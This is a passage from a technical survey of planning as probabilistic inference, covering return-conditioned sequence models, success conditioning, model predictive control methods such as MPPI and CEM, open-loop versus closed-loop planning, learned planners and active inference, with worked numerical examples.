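The upper right cell is Levine's method, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues recover from their framework by letting $\lambda$ go to zero and keeping an entropy bonus. The upper left cell is the original exact posterior. They show that it correctly solves a problem that rewards both risk and randomness, with an entropy bonus weighted by $1/\lambda$.

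### What the experiments tested

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed value belief propagation, an approximate algorithm for environments whose state has many parts. They compared it with other types of inference on 5,000 small random environments with four time steps and a single reward at the end. When the dynamics were highly random, the algorithm estimated the best achievable value more accurately and chose better next actions than the other types of inference, including exact marginal MAP. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because they had no approximation error and ignoring surprises made little difference.

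Another test shows the problem with a fixed plan. The agent has seven time steps and must end at a goal position. A dial starts at its highest setting, where the agent can jump to the goal from any other position, but the action it needs depends on where it is. Since chance determines its position, it can't choose that action in advance. Turning the dial down lets the same action reach the goal from any position, but cuts the reward from 1 to 0.33. Value belief propagation kept the dial at its highest setting and jumped at the last step, earning 1. A planner based on marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the dial down and earned 0.33, although it could replan at every step. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13. The marginal MAP planner made the opposite mistake to optimistic inference. It underestimated the agent's control because it planned as if the agent couldn't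 respond to what it observed.

The third comparison used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, each with ten problems. Value belief propagation roughly matched the best existing methods on the four domains that were almost deterministic. It clearly beat the marginal MAP planner on the other two, which had randomness of 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results support planning for one's future reactions, but they provide little evidence about $\lambda$. In the random environments the reward was all or nothing, so every $\lambda$ ranks policies the same way, by their chance of success. In the competition domains, the new planners ran with $\lambda$ at or near zero. Neither test combined a large, unlikely reward with a $\lambda$ that would have made the planner overrate its chances of getting it.

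### Models that learn from lucky runs

Some agents learn an action posterior directly from recorded behaviour. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 model with a language model's architecture, learns to predict the next action from past states and actions and the return still to come, meaning the sum of later rewards. When a user enters a high target return, the model produces the actions that went with such returns in its data. The action prior is the policy of whoever generated the data.

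If such a model were trained on records of the gamble above, a target of 3 would make it gamble every time, because no safe run returned 3. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests a similar case with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One action always paid 1, and the other two were gambles that lost on average. Among the recorded runs that earned 1, two-thirds had taken the sure action and one-third had won a gamble with an average return of −2.5. A model that imitates those runs earns an average of 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or −0.17, when its target is 1. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

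They also used two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that with a probability of 20% it failed to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a nearly optimal player. The other half came from a player that put every piece in the rightmost column and won only if the opponent failed to block. In a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, new tiles appear in random places and the agent wins by making a tile of 128. The maximum score is 1 in all three tasks, and the table gives each method's best average:

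| Task | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action, so it averages over good and bad luck. The evidence from Connect Four is weaker than the table suggests, because Paster and colleagues give conflicting figures for return conditioning. Their discussion puts its best score at 0.2, but a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In the game 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with all five million frames of data than with 5% of them, as expected from the argument about proportions.

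ESPER is their remedy. It rests on a theorem about targets. Let $z$ be the target, such as a return of 3. An ideal model trained on unlimited data reliably achieves $z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\, z) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Knowing that a run hit the target must give no information about its chance events beyond what the earlier states and actions give. Choosing the safe action passes this test, but winning a gamble does not. An earlier draft of the theorem conditioned only on the latest state and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, so the corrected version conditions on the whole history.

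To find targets that pass, ESPER first sorts the recorded runs into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and a second uses them to help predict the next state. Training pushes the first network toward clusters that reveal the agent's behaviour but don't help the second network predict chance events. ESPER then labels each run with the average return of its cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on the new labels. If it separated the gambles from the safe runs in the opening example, a winning gamble would be labelled 0.6 instead of 3, and asking for the highest label would produce the safe action. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the dynamics, and its results can vary with the clusters it finds. In deterministic tasks it reduces to conditioning on return.

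Rawat reports a more general limit, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022. Conditioning on return is guaranteed to recover an optimal policy only if the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a unique best action. The problem also arises in engineering. *Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation* (2024) applied a Decision Transformer to a radio transmitter that must match its data rate to a changing channel, and found that randomness in the channel kept the model from conditioning correctly over long sequences. Several of the later variants that *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) cites add a learned estimate of value or advantage (how much better an action is than the average action in the same state). Such estimates average over luck, as ESPER's labels do.

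### When imitating success is safe

The courier robot in the first section also conditioned on success, yet its chance of arriving on time rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why. If success is a yes-or-no event that really occurs, imitating the actions taken in successful runs never lowers the probability of success. In a one-step task, the relative improvement equals a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

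$$\frac{\text{new success rate} - \text{old success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a\big[p(\text{success}\mid a)\big]}{(\text{old success rate})^2}.$$

The variance is over actions drawn from the old policy. For the courier robot, both sides equal 0.33. In longer tasks, action-influence sets a lower limit on the relative improvement from each state.

Action-influence measures controllability, and when it is small, the method barely changes the policy. Russo's example has two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If the policy starts by choosing each option half the time, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

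Russo also warns against confusing the states that appear in successful runs with those that the new policy will visit. Successful runs result from both good actions and luck, and imitation can reproduce only the actions. In text generation, the two sets of states are the same because adding a chosen word to a text has only one result. Language-model developers, who often fine-tune on successful answers, therefore avoid this error.

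The guarantee applies to the chosen definition of success, which may not match the reward. Suppose the agent in the gamble example counts any run that earns at least 1 as a success. Imitating successful runs then raises the probability of the safe action from 50% to 83%, and the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.93. With a threshold of 2, only winning gambles count as successes, so the agent learns to gamble every time and the average reward falls to 0.60. Russo notes that such thresholds can amplify improvement but risk departing from the true objective.

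Language-model agents can make a related mistake when they write lessons from single runs into memory. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave eleven models a choice between two tools with long records, one of which succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. After the better tool failed by chance, the model wrote a lesson, and a fresh session read it along with the full record. These sessions picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant fact. Some of those choices were defensible, because a recent failure can indicate a lasting fault. When the record stated that failures were independent, the lessons had a smaller effect, about 4 percentage points instead of 18. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no detectable effect. The error therefore came from treating bad luck as a reason to change, which is different from the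 error that return-conditioned models make.

### Replaying the same luck

A learning agent can reduce this confusion by estimating what another action would have done under the same circumstances. An ordinary world model can't provide this estimate, because it draws new chance events in each simulation. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study counterfactual world models in *Look Back*. These models take a recorded step as an extra input and predict how it would have gone with a different action and the same luck. The next state is written as $s' = f(s,a,u)$, where $u$ is everything chance contributed. The model infers what it can about $u$ from the record, then predicts $s'$ for a different $a$.

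One way to train such a model is on pairs of runs that share the same chance events, which a simulator can provide. Kim and colleagues avoid the need for such pairs by using a diffusion model, a network that generates an image of the next state from random noise. They run it backwards to find the noise that would have produced the recorded image, then forwards from that noise with a different action. Under ideal conditions, this can give exact counterfactuals even if the model has the wrong probabilities for chance events, because the error affects both directions and cancels.

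The learning algorithm compares the return of the action taken with what the alternatives would have returned under the same luck, and makes the action more probable if it did better. If the counterfactuals are exact and the luck doesn't depend on the policy, this gives the correct direction of improvement on average. It is also less noisy than comparing independent simulations if luck mostly raises or lowers the returns of all actions together. With four runs per comparison, the proof that it is less noisy requires the spread due to this shared luck to be at least 3.8 times the spread due to luck that changes the differences between actions. The gamble example falls far short of this because its luck affects only one of the two actions, and with an even policy both spreads equal 0.6.

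Kim and colleagues tested the diffusion version on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where obstacles appear at random whatever the player does. The counterfactual model kept the recorded obstacles in place better than an ordinary world model, with an average pixel error of 2.34 against 9.57. Over fifteen training runs, agents that learned with it hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents that used the ordinary model. The 7.9% figure had a standard deviation of 14 points across runs, so a few failed runs may explain much of the gap. Average survival times were closer, at 109 and 98.

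Counterfactuals of this kind help an agent learn from what has already happened, but when it acts, it doesn't yet know the luck in a future run. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues analyse determinization in hindsight, a planning method that draws the chance events in advance, finds the best plan for each draw and averages the results. In the opening example, it would take the gamble in the 20% of draws where the gamble wins and the safe action in the rest. The average is 1.4, but an agent that has to choose before it sees the outcome can't average more than 1.

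## Model predictive control: inferring a plan, taking one step, replanning

Model predictive control (MPC) lets an agent respond to chance outcomes it couldn't predict. The agent finds a good plan over a short horizon, executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again from there. The courier robot might plan 20 seconds ahead instead of ten minutes, and replan every second.

A short horizon keeps the calculation manageable, but the plan leaves out whatever happens after its last step. A car that plans only two seconds ahead can pick up so much speed that no later plan can stop it from hitting a wall. Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, train a network to recognise states from which the car can stay safe, and penalise plans that leave those states. Many designers instead add to each plan's score an estimate of the reward after its last step.

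### The most probable plan and the average plan

Control engineers usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If $S(\mathbf{a})$ is the total cost that the world model predicts for a plan $\mathbf{a}$, and $\alpha$ is the temperature, the posterior over plans is

$$p(\mathbf{a}\mid \mathcal{O}=1) \propto p(\mathbf{a})\,\exp\big(-S(\mathbf{a})/\alpha\big).$$

Classical MPC looks for the plan with the lowest cost. Garrett, Yan and Kingston (2026) point out in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* that this is the most probable plan when the action prior is uniform. Many sampling-based methods instead average a large number of simulated plans, which estimates the posterior mean.

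Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, attributes the popularity of sampling to the fact that it requires little of the model. Classical solvers often follow gradients, which don't help when the cost jumps, as it does in a collision. A sampling method only has to simulate plans and add up their costs.

### MPPI step by step

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is the most widely used of these methods, according to Honda. The controller repeats five steps:

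1. Shift the previous plan forward by one action, and draw many variations of it by adding Gaussian noise.
2. Run each variation through the world model and add up its costs.
3. Give each variation the weight $\exp(-S/\alpha)$, then divide by the sum of the weights.
4. Average the variations using these weights.
5. Execute the first action of the average, observe the new state and start again.

The weights leave out the prior because plans that are more probable under the prior are already sampled more often.

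Suppose a car's controller has sampled three plans, with costs of 1, 2 and 4. Their first actions are steering commands of 1 (left), 0 (straight on) and −1 (right).

| Cost | First action | Weight at temperature 1 | Weight at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| **Average action** | | **0.67** | **0.88** |

At the lower temperature, the result is closer to the command of the lowest-cost plan. At a temperature of 10, the costs hardly affect the result, and the command is 0.10, close to the plain average of 0.

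Lower temperatures also make the result depend on fewer samples. A common measure of how many samples contribute is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights after division by their sum. The three plans count as 1.8 samples at a temperature of 1 and as 1.3 at 0.5. If one plan out of a thousand has nearly all the weight, the car's behaviour depends on whether the noise produced a good plan. Honda considers it an open problem to predict how many samples a task will need. Yin and colleagues add that dividing by the sum of the weights biases the average when there are few samples, though the bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

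Averaging fails when a bad plan lies between two good ones. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or right, the average plan leads straight into the obstacle. In practice, random fluctuations favor one side as the robot gets closer, so MPPI tends to choose late, while a deterministic planner picks a side from far away. Honda warns that this delay can be dangerous when the surroundings change quickly.

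The action prior in MPPI is the agent's plan from the previous step, with noise added. This makes it a better guess at the agent's next action than a fixed default. But it records what the agent intended, whereas a self-model records what the agent did. The noise can also be a prediction of how far the agent's actions will stray from its intentions. Honda retells Kappen's example of a spider that can cross a pond on a narrow bridge or walk around it. A sober spider should take the bridge, but a drunk one should walk around because it can't step exactly where it intends. The spread of the prior represents the spider's clumsiness, which determines the better route.

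### Other ways to use the samples

*Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2019) shows that several planners estimate the same kind of posterior but define success differently. MPPI uses the exponential. The cross-entropy method (CEM) counts a plan as a success if it ranks among the best, say the top tenth, and ignores differences within that group. It averages these plans, refits the spread of the noise to them and samples again, usually for several rounds. Predictive sampling, an even simpler method, keeps only the best plan. Given the three plans above, predictive sampling would steer at 1, MPPI at 0.67, and CEM at 0.5 if it kept the best two. When the world model is uncertain, Okada and Taniguchi average a plan's return before they apply the success formula. This avoids the optimism that comes from averaging exponentials, and it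 worked better in their tests.

Stein variational MPC keeps several plans in play and moves them all at once. With $M$ plans, plan $i$ moves in the direction

$$\phi(\mathbf{a}^i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[k(\mathbf{a}^j,\mathbf{a}^i)\,\nabla_{\mathbf{a}^j}\log p(\mathbf{a}^j\mid\mathcal{O}=1) + \nabla_{\mathbf{a}^j}k(\mathbf{a}^j,\mathbf{a}^i)\Big],$$

where $k$ is a number that is large when two plans are similar. The term with the logarithm pulls plans toward higher probability. The gradient of $k$ pushes similar plans apart, so the set can hold a route on each side of an obstacle.

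Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior*, draw the starting plans from a learned policy and score them with a learned value function. The robot then executes the first action of the best plan instead of averaging across plans. In simulation, their robot arm reached targets among obstacles in 83% of attempts, compared with 73% for TD-MPC, which runs MPPI in a learned world model, and 20% for Stein variational MPC without the learned parts. Without obstacles, the version with no learned parts succeeded in every attempt and theirs in 89%, so the learned guidance helped only on the harder task.

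Garrett and colleagues build plans one action at a time using sequential Monte Carlo, a technique originally developed to estimate hidden states. The algorithm extends every candidate plan by one action, adds the cost and updates the weights. When the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of the number of candidates, it resamples, copying candidates in proportion to their weights and dropping the rest. Without resampling, the algorithm becomes predictive sampling, MPPI or CEM, depending on how it combines the finished plans.

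Resampling was tested on a simulated car that had to cross a field of obstacles, with 1,024 candidates and 128 maps for each plan length. The planner kept the best candidate, and the car followed it without replanning. Resampling cut the collision rate from 12% to 3% for plans with 5 control points, and from 95% to 66% for plans with 28.

Where the candidates came from mattered more than resampling or averaging. In another task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block around obstacles to a target. The usual planners drew candidates by adding Gaussian noise to the old plan. Garrett and colleagues replaced the noise with a short program that moves the robot's hand toward the block, to a random point on a circle around it, or a short distance at random. With seven obstacles in simulation, three of the four planners using Gaussian noise scored close to zero, while those using the program succeeded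 in 92% to 100% of trials. On a real arm, with 20 trials per method, planners using Gaussian noise succeeded in 10% to 15%. With the program, the planner succeeded in 75% when it averaged plans as MPPI does and 90% when it kept the best one, a difference of only three trials.

With one obstacle and 16 candidates, resampling cut the success rate from 96% to 64%, probably because the copies left too few different plans. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics. If outcomes were partly random, it would copy candidates that had done well only by luck.

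### A false prediction about the agent itself

These planners all score fixed sequences of actions, but an MPC agent takes one action, observes the result and plans again, so its later actions depend on what it sees. Control theorists call a plan that ignores later observations open-loop, and a policy that responds to them closed-loop. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) calls the mixture, in which the agent recomputes a fixed plan at every step, *open-loop feedback control*. Each candidate's score is then based on the false prediction that the agent will carry out the whole sequence without replanning.

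Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent can open one door, which ends the task, or look behind them first, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

| What the agent evaluates | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Open a door now | 0.5 |
| Look, then open the left door whatever it saw | 0.4 |
| Look, then open the door with the prize | 0.9 |

A planner that scores fixed plans gives guessing 0.5 and looking first 0.4, so it guesses. Replanning can't help, because the guess ends the task. If something made the agent look first, it would replan after seeing the prize and earn 0.9. Its world model is accurate. It undervalues looking by 0.5 only because it treats the outcome as luck, when its own later choice would determine it. It scores looking as if it would open the left door even after seeing the prize behind the right one.

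*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) defines the value of information as the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value. Here it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the penalty for looking were 0.5 or more, the difference would be zero and guessing would be the right choice.

The same error can occur without any act of looking, as it did when the marginal MAP planner turned down its dial. In a smaller example from Murphy, starting with down gives a reward of 20. Starting with up leads by chance to one of two states, and each needs a different second move to get 30 instead of nothing. Both fixed plans that start with up average 15, so an open-loop planner chooses down, although an agent that chooses its second move based on the state it reaches can get 30 every time.

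In a task with a fixed end and an accurate model, replanning does no worse on average than sticking to the best fixed plan, because the agent can always continue that plan. The false prediction that the agent will follow its whole plan does no harm in deterministic tasks where the agent knows the state. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) discusses a controller that responds to observations but treats its estimate of the state as exact. This is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where the controller's actions don't change how much it will learn about the state. It can be suboptimal when actions affect the quality of observations, as looking behind a door does.

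### Planning over policies

The cure is to evaluate policies, so that the calculation includes the agent's later responses. For two actions with an observation $o$ between them and a total reward $R$, the two calculations are

$$\text{fixed plan: } \max_{a_1,a_2}\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,a_2], \qquad \text{policy: } \max_{a_1}\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a_2}\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,o,a_2]\Big].$$

In the policy calculation, the agent chooses $a_2$ separately for each observation. Determinization in hindsight chooses the whole plan separately for each draw of the chance events, as if the agent could foresee them. It would therefore value the door task at 1, since in every draw some plan opens the correct door without looking. The true value is 0.9, and the fixed plans are worth 0.5.

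There are far more policies than plans. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 32 five-step plans and more than two billion five-step policies. Dynamic programming avoids listing every policy, but it still has to compute what the agent would do after each possible series of observations. The planner in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* saves computation by considering future observations only where they are valuable enough and planning open-loop elsewhere.

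*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* tests the difference in a maze with two possible goal positions and a cue that shows which is correct. Two of the planners had the same objective, which included a bonus for information, and both replanned at every step. They differed only in whether planned actions could depend on future states and on what the cue would show. Both visited the cue in all 100 episodes, but the planner whose planned actions could depend on these things earned the full reward in 98 episodes and the other, an open-loop planner, in 1. A bonus for information can therefore make an open-loop planner collect information it hasn't planned to use.

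Another planner in the same test had dependent actions but no bonus. It never visited the cue and reached the correct goal in 44% of episodes, about as often as it would have by guessing. This is probably because its planned actions could depend on the true goal position even if the agent would not yet have seen the cue. For planning over policies to work, each action must depend only on what the agent will know when it acts.

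### Planning with learned world models

Planners for learned world models often score fixed sequences and add an estimate of the later reward at the end. In many systems, this estimate assumes that a learned policy takes over after the plan's last step. But the agent will go on using the planner, so the estimate contains another false self-prediction. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, separate it from ordinary estimation error:

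$$\hat V - V^{\text{planner}} = \big(\hat V - V^{\text{policy}}\big) + \big(V^{\text{policy}} - V^{\text{planner}}\big).$$

Here $\hat V$ is the network's estimate, and $V^{\text{policy}}$ and $V^{\text{planner}}$ are the true returns from following the policy and the planner. Better training of $\hat V$ reduces $\hat V - V^{\text{policy}}$, but $V^{\text{policy}} - V^{\text{planner}}$ remains until the policy behaves like the planner.

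Two earlier systems, BMPC and BOOM, train the policy to match the planner. Their policies are Gaussian, so they have only one peak, but a planner that samples at random may choose quite different actions from the same state. Ye and Elsheikh use a diffusion model, which can represent several peaks. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, their agent's value estimate ended with an error of 7% of the true return, compared with 29% for BOOM and 76% for BMPC. Over seven humanoid tasks, their agent's average return was 12% higher than BOOM's and 57% higher than BMPC's. Better self-prediction probably explains only part of the improvement. The training also favours the planner's more valuable actions, and when Ye and Elsheikh removed this preference on another task, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return.

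Learned policies also help planners decide where to search. Power and Berenson (2022), in *Variational Inference MPC using Normalizing Flows and Out-of-Distribution Projection*, drew half of MPPI's candidate plans from a learned distribution and made the other half by perturbing the old plan. The learned distribution was good at finding routes without collisions, and perturbation at refining them. In unfamiliar surroundings, they altered the map given to the learned distribution to look more like the training maps, but still judged plans in the true environment.

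More recent systems start from large pretrained policies. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026) draws sample actions from Octo, a robot policy that takes verbal instructions, to set the initial mean and spread for MPPI. The instruction affects only these samples, and the world model scores plans by how close they come to a goal image. *PILOT* (2026) takes only the starting mean for CEM from a policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The search can then move away from the policy's proposal if the world model predicts that another plan will come closer to the current subgoal. In these systems, the action prior mainly determines where the search begins, whereas in exact inference it pulls the final answer toward itself.

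A good starting point can greatly reduce the sampling a planner needs. In *PRISM*, a planner with a learned prior and 32 candidates per round beat one with 128 candidates and no prior by 8 to 35 percentage points on four tasks. On one of these tasks, moving a two-joint arm to a target, the planner with the prior succeeded in 60% of attempts, even though no run in the task's training data had met the success criterion.

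### Learning the search itself

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, replace the hand-designed search with a learned one. Their planner, RP1, starts with a plan of zeros and runs it through the world model. A network called the critic estimates how many steps the predicted final state is from the goal. A second network receives the plan, this estimate and the gradient of the estimate with respect to each action, then outputs a change to the plan. RP1 repeats this several times. The second network never receives the state or the goal directly, so it has to learn how to improve plans rather than which actions suit which situation.

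RP1 simulates 9 plans per decision, while CEM simulates 9,000. The table gives success rates on one of the two world models that Sommer and Schilling tested, using whichever of two scoring methods worked better for CEM:

| Task | CEM | RP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate between two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Move an arm to a target, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 95.3% |
| Move a cube, goal 25 steps away | 80.0% | 92.7% |
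| Move a cube, goal 100 steps away | 77.7% | 85.3% |

The gains on the cube tasks are larger than they look, because doing nothing already counts as success in 56% of the 25-step trials and 45% of the 100-step trials. On the two-room task, the strongest competing method was L2O-MPC, another learned planner, which reached 92.7% success with 256 simulated plans. A graphics processor can simulate many plans at once, so RP1's thousandfold reduction in simulation makes a single decision only 13 times faster than with CEM. When 50 planners share one processor, RP1 is 67 times faster.

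RP1 can also exploit errors in the world model. In some failed cube trials, the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even though the grasp missed, and the planner treated this error as something it could control. Sommer and Schilling collected runs from the trained planner, including its failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success on the 25-step task rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other.

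Like classical MPC, RP1 looks for a single best sequence and assumes that the agent will follow it. We can't tell from these tests how much that assumption hurts performance, because the agent receives an image of the goal and the method assumes deterministic dynamics. RP1 also needs retraining for each new world model and goal distance. Sommer and Schilling didn't compare it with a policy that uses the same critic but acts without planning.

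## Active inference: planning from preferred observations and expected information

Most of the planners described so far score a plan by its reward, and seek information only when they can predict a use for it or when a designer adds a bonus for seeking it. Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. In active inference, the agent scores every plan partly by how much it expects to learn, and a distribution over observations replaces the reward, giving high probability to the observations the agent wants.

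### Variational free energy

The theory begins with perception. An agent receives an observation $o$ and has to infer the hidden state $s$ behind it. Exact inference is often too slow, so the agent takes an approximate belief $q(s)$ from a manageable family and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy:

$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(s) - \log p(o,s)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big) - \log p(o).$$

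The divergence is zero when $q$ equals the exact posterior. The remaining term, $-\log p(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, which the agent can't change by adjusting $q$.

Suppose the courier robot hears voices from the corridor. It had thought the corridor equally likely to be crowded or empty, and its model gives voices a probability of 0.8 in a crowded corridor and 0.2 in an empty one. The surprise is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the robot keeps its even odds, its free energy is 0.92. If it raises the probability of a crowd to 0.8, the free energy falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value.

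Free energy can also be written as complexity minus accuracy:

$$F[q] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(o\mid s)\big].$$

Complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior, so an agent that minimises free energy changes its beliefs no more than the observation requires. When planning, however, an active inference agent favours observations that it expects to change its beliefs a lot. Much of the dispute about the theory concerns this difference.

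In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) summarises Friston's free energy principle as the idea that the brain seeks to minimise surprise. Gershman shows that, for an agent that only observes, minimising free energy over all possible distributions is the same as Bayesian inference. An agent that acts can also influence which observations it receives.

### Preferences and expected free energy

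The preference prior $\hat p(o)$ encodes the goal. If the courier robot's preference prior gives arriving on time a probability of 0.9, the preference cost $-\log \hat p(o)$ is 0.11 nats for arriving on time and 2.30 for arriving late. The robot still uses its world model, not the preference prior, to predict whether it will arrive on time. A designer who already has a reward $r(o)$ can set $\hat p(o) \propto \exp(r(o))$, the same exponential that the optimality variable uses.

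The agent scores a plan $\mathbf{a}$ by its expected free energy (EFE), where lower is better. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define it for preferences over states as

$$G(\mathbf{a}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q(s\mid\mathbf{a})}{\hat p(s)}\Big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{1}{q(o\mid s,\theta)}\Big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q(\theta\mid o,s)}{q(\theta\mid s)}\Big]}_{\text{novelty}},$$

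where $s$ and $o$ cover all future steps and $\theta$ stands for the uncertain parameters of the world model.

Risk measures how much the predicted states differ from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state and the parameters, as when fog covers the robot's camera. Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about the parameters, for example by trying a lift whose reliability it doesn't know. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) splits novelty into two terms, one for how states produce observations and one for how actions change states.

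When preferences are over observations, many papers use a different split. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) writes EFE as expected preference cost minus expected information about hidden states (salience), minus novelty. If the agent's inference is exact, cost minus salience equals risk plus ambiguity, where risk now compares predicted with preferred observations. A clear view of the state therefore counts as low ambiguity in one version and high salience in the other.

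This score can lead to odd choices. Suppose the robot could also use a tunnel that always gets it there on time. The robot will see clearly whether it arrived on time, so ambiguity is zero.

| Route | Chance of arriving on time | Expected preference cost | Information from finding out | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Yard | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Tunnel | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

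The yard scores better than the certain route because its outcomes match the preference prior exactly, including the 10% of late arrivals. Put another way, the robot gets credit for resolving its uncertainty about a chance event. A designer who wants the robot to be on time every time needs a stronger preference. With a preferred probability of 0.999, the tunnel scores better, at 0.001 compared with 0.37 for the yard.

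Agents usually select a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$, as *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes. Many active inference papers call such a plan a "policy".

### The preference scale as an exploration weight

Suppose plan A has an expected preference penalty of 1 nat and teaches the robot nothing. Plan B has a penalty of 1.5 nats but takes the robot past a sign that shows which of two loading doors is open. If each door is equally likely to be the open one, the robot gains $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information from the sign.

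| | Preference cost | Information | EFE | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Plan B | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Plan A, preferences tripled | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Plan B, preferences tripled | 4.5 | 0.69 | 3.81 | 0.31 |

Plan B is better with the original preferences, but tripling them makes plan A better because the value of the information stays at 0.69 nats. The ranking changes when the preferences are 1.39 times their original size.

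Expected free energy has an implicit exploration weight. Nuijten and de Vries make it explicit with a preference prior proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the reward. Dividing the reward by $\tau$ ranks plans in the same way as keeping the reward and multiplying all information gains by $\tau$, so the designer still has to choose how much weight to give information gain relative to reward.

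The shape of the preference prior also affects performance and learning. Torresan and colleagues compared four versions in a grid world, with strong or weak goals and with or without intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions changed the environment.

EFE also assigns value to information that is irrelevant to the goal. If both loading doors led to the right ward, the sign would still be worth 0.69 nats, as long as the robot's model includes the doors as an uncertain state.

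### Comparison with control as inference

Levine's framework with optimality variables is usually called control as inference. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) put it in the same notation as active inference and found that the main difference is where the goal enters each framework.

| | Control as inference | Active inference |
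|---|---|---|
| Where the goal enters | The probability that the optimality variable is "yes" | A prior over observations |
| Model used for scoring | An accurate world model with an extra variable | A model biased toward preferred observations |
| What the agent usually infers | A policy | A fixed plan |
| Source of exploration | Randomness in the actions | Expected information |

Whether to infer plans or policies is only a convention, since Millidge and colleagues derive both versions of each framework. In either framework, inferring a policy adds a penalty for departing from the action prior.

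The place of the goal explains the information term. In active inference, the biased model is $\hat p(o)\,q(s\mid o)$, a preference over observations multiplied by what each observation would imply about the state. The score compares this with the agent's predicted states $q(s\mid\mathbf{a})$, so it contains

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(s\mid\mathbf{a}) - \log q(s\mid o)\big],$$

which is minus the expected information about the state. Control as inference leaves the model of states alone and multiplies in the probability of success. If the predicted states follow the world model, the state terms cancel and no information gain remains. To check this, Millidge and colleagues moved the goal in active inference from the prior to the likelihood (the probability of an observation given the state). The information gain disappeared, and the result matched control as inference in fully observed environments.

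Control as inference includes a penalty for ambiguous observations when the agent can't see the whole state. Its bonus for random actions also produces some exploration, but without directing the agent toward what it doesn't know.

### Does EFE follow from the free energy principle?

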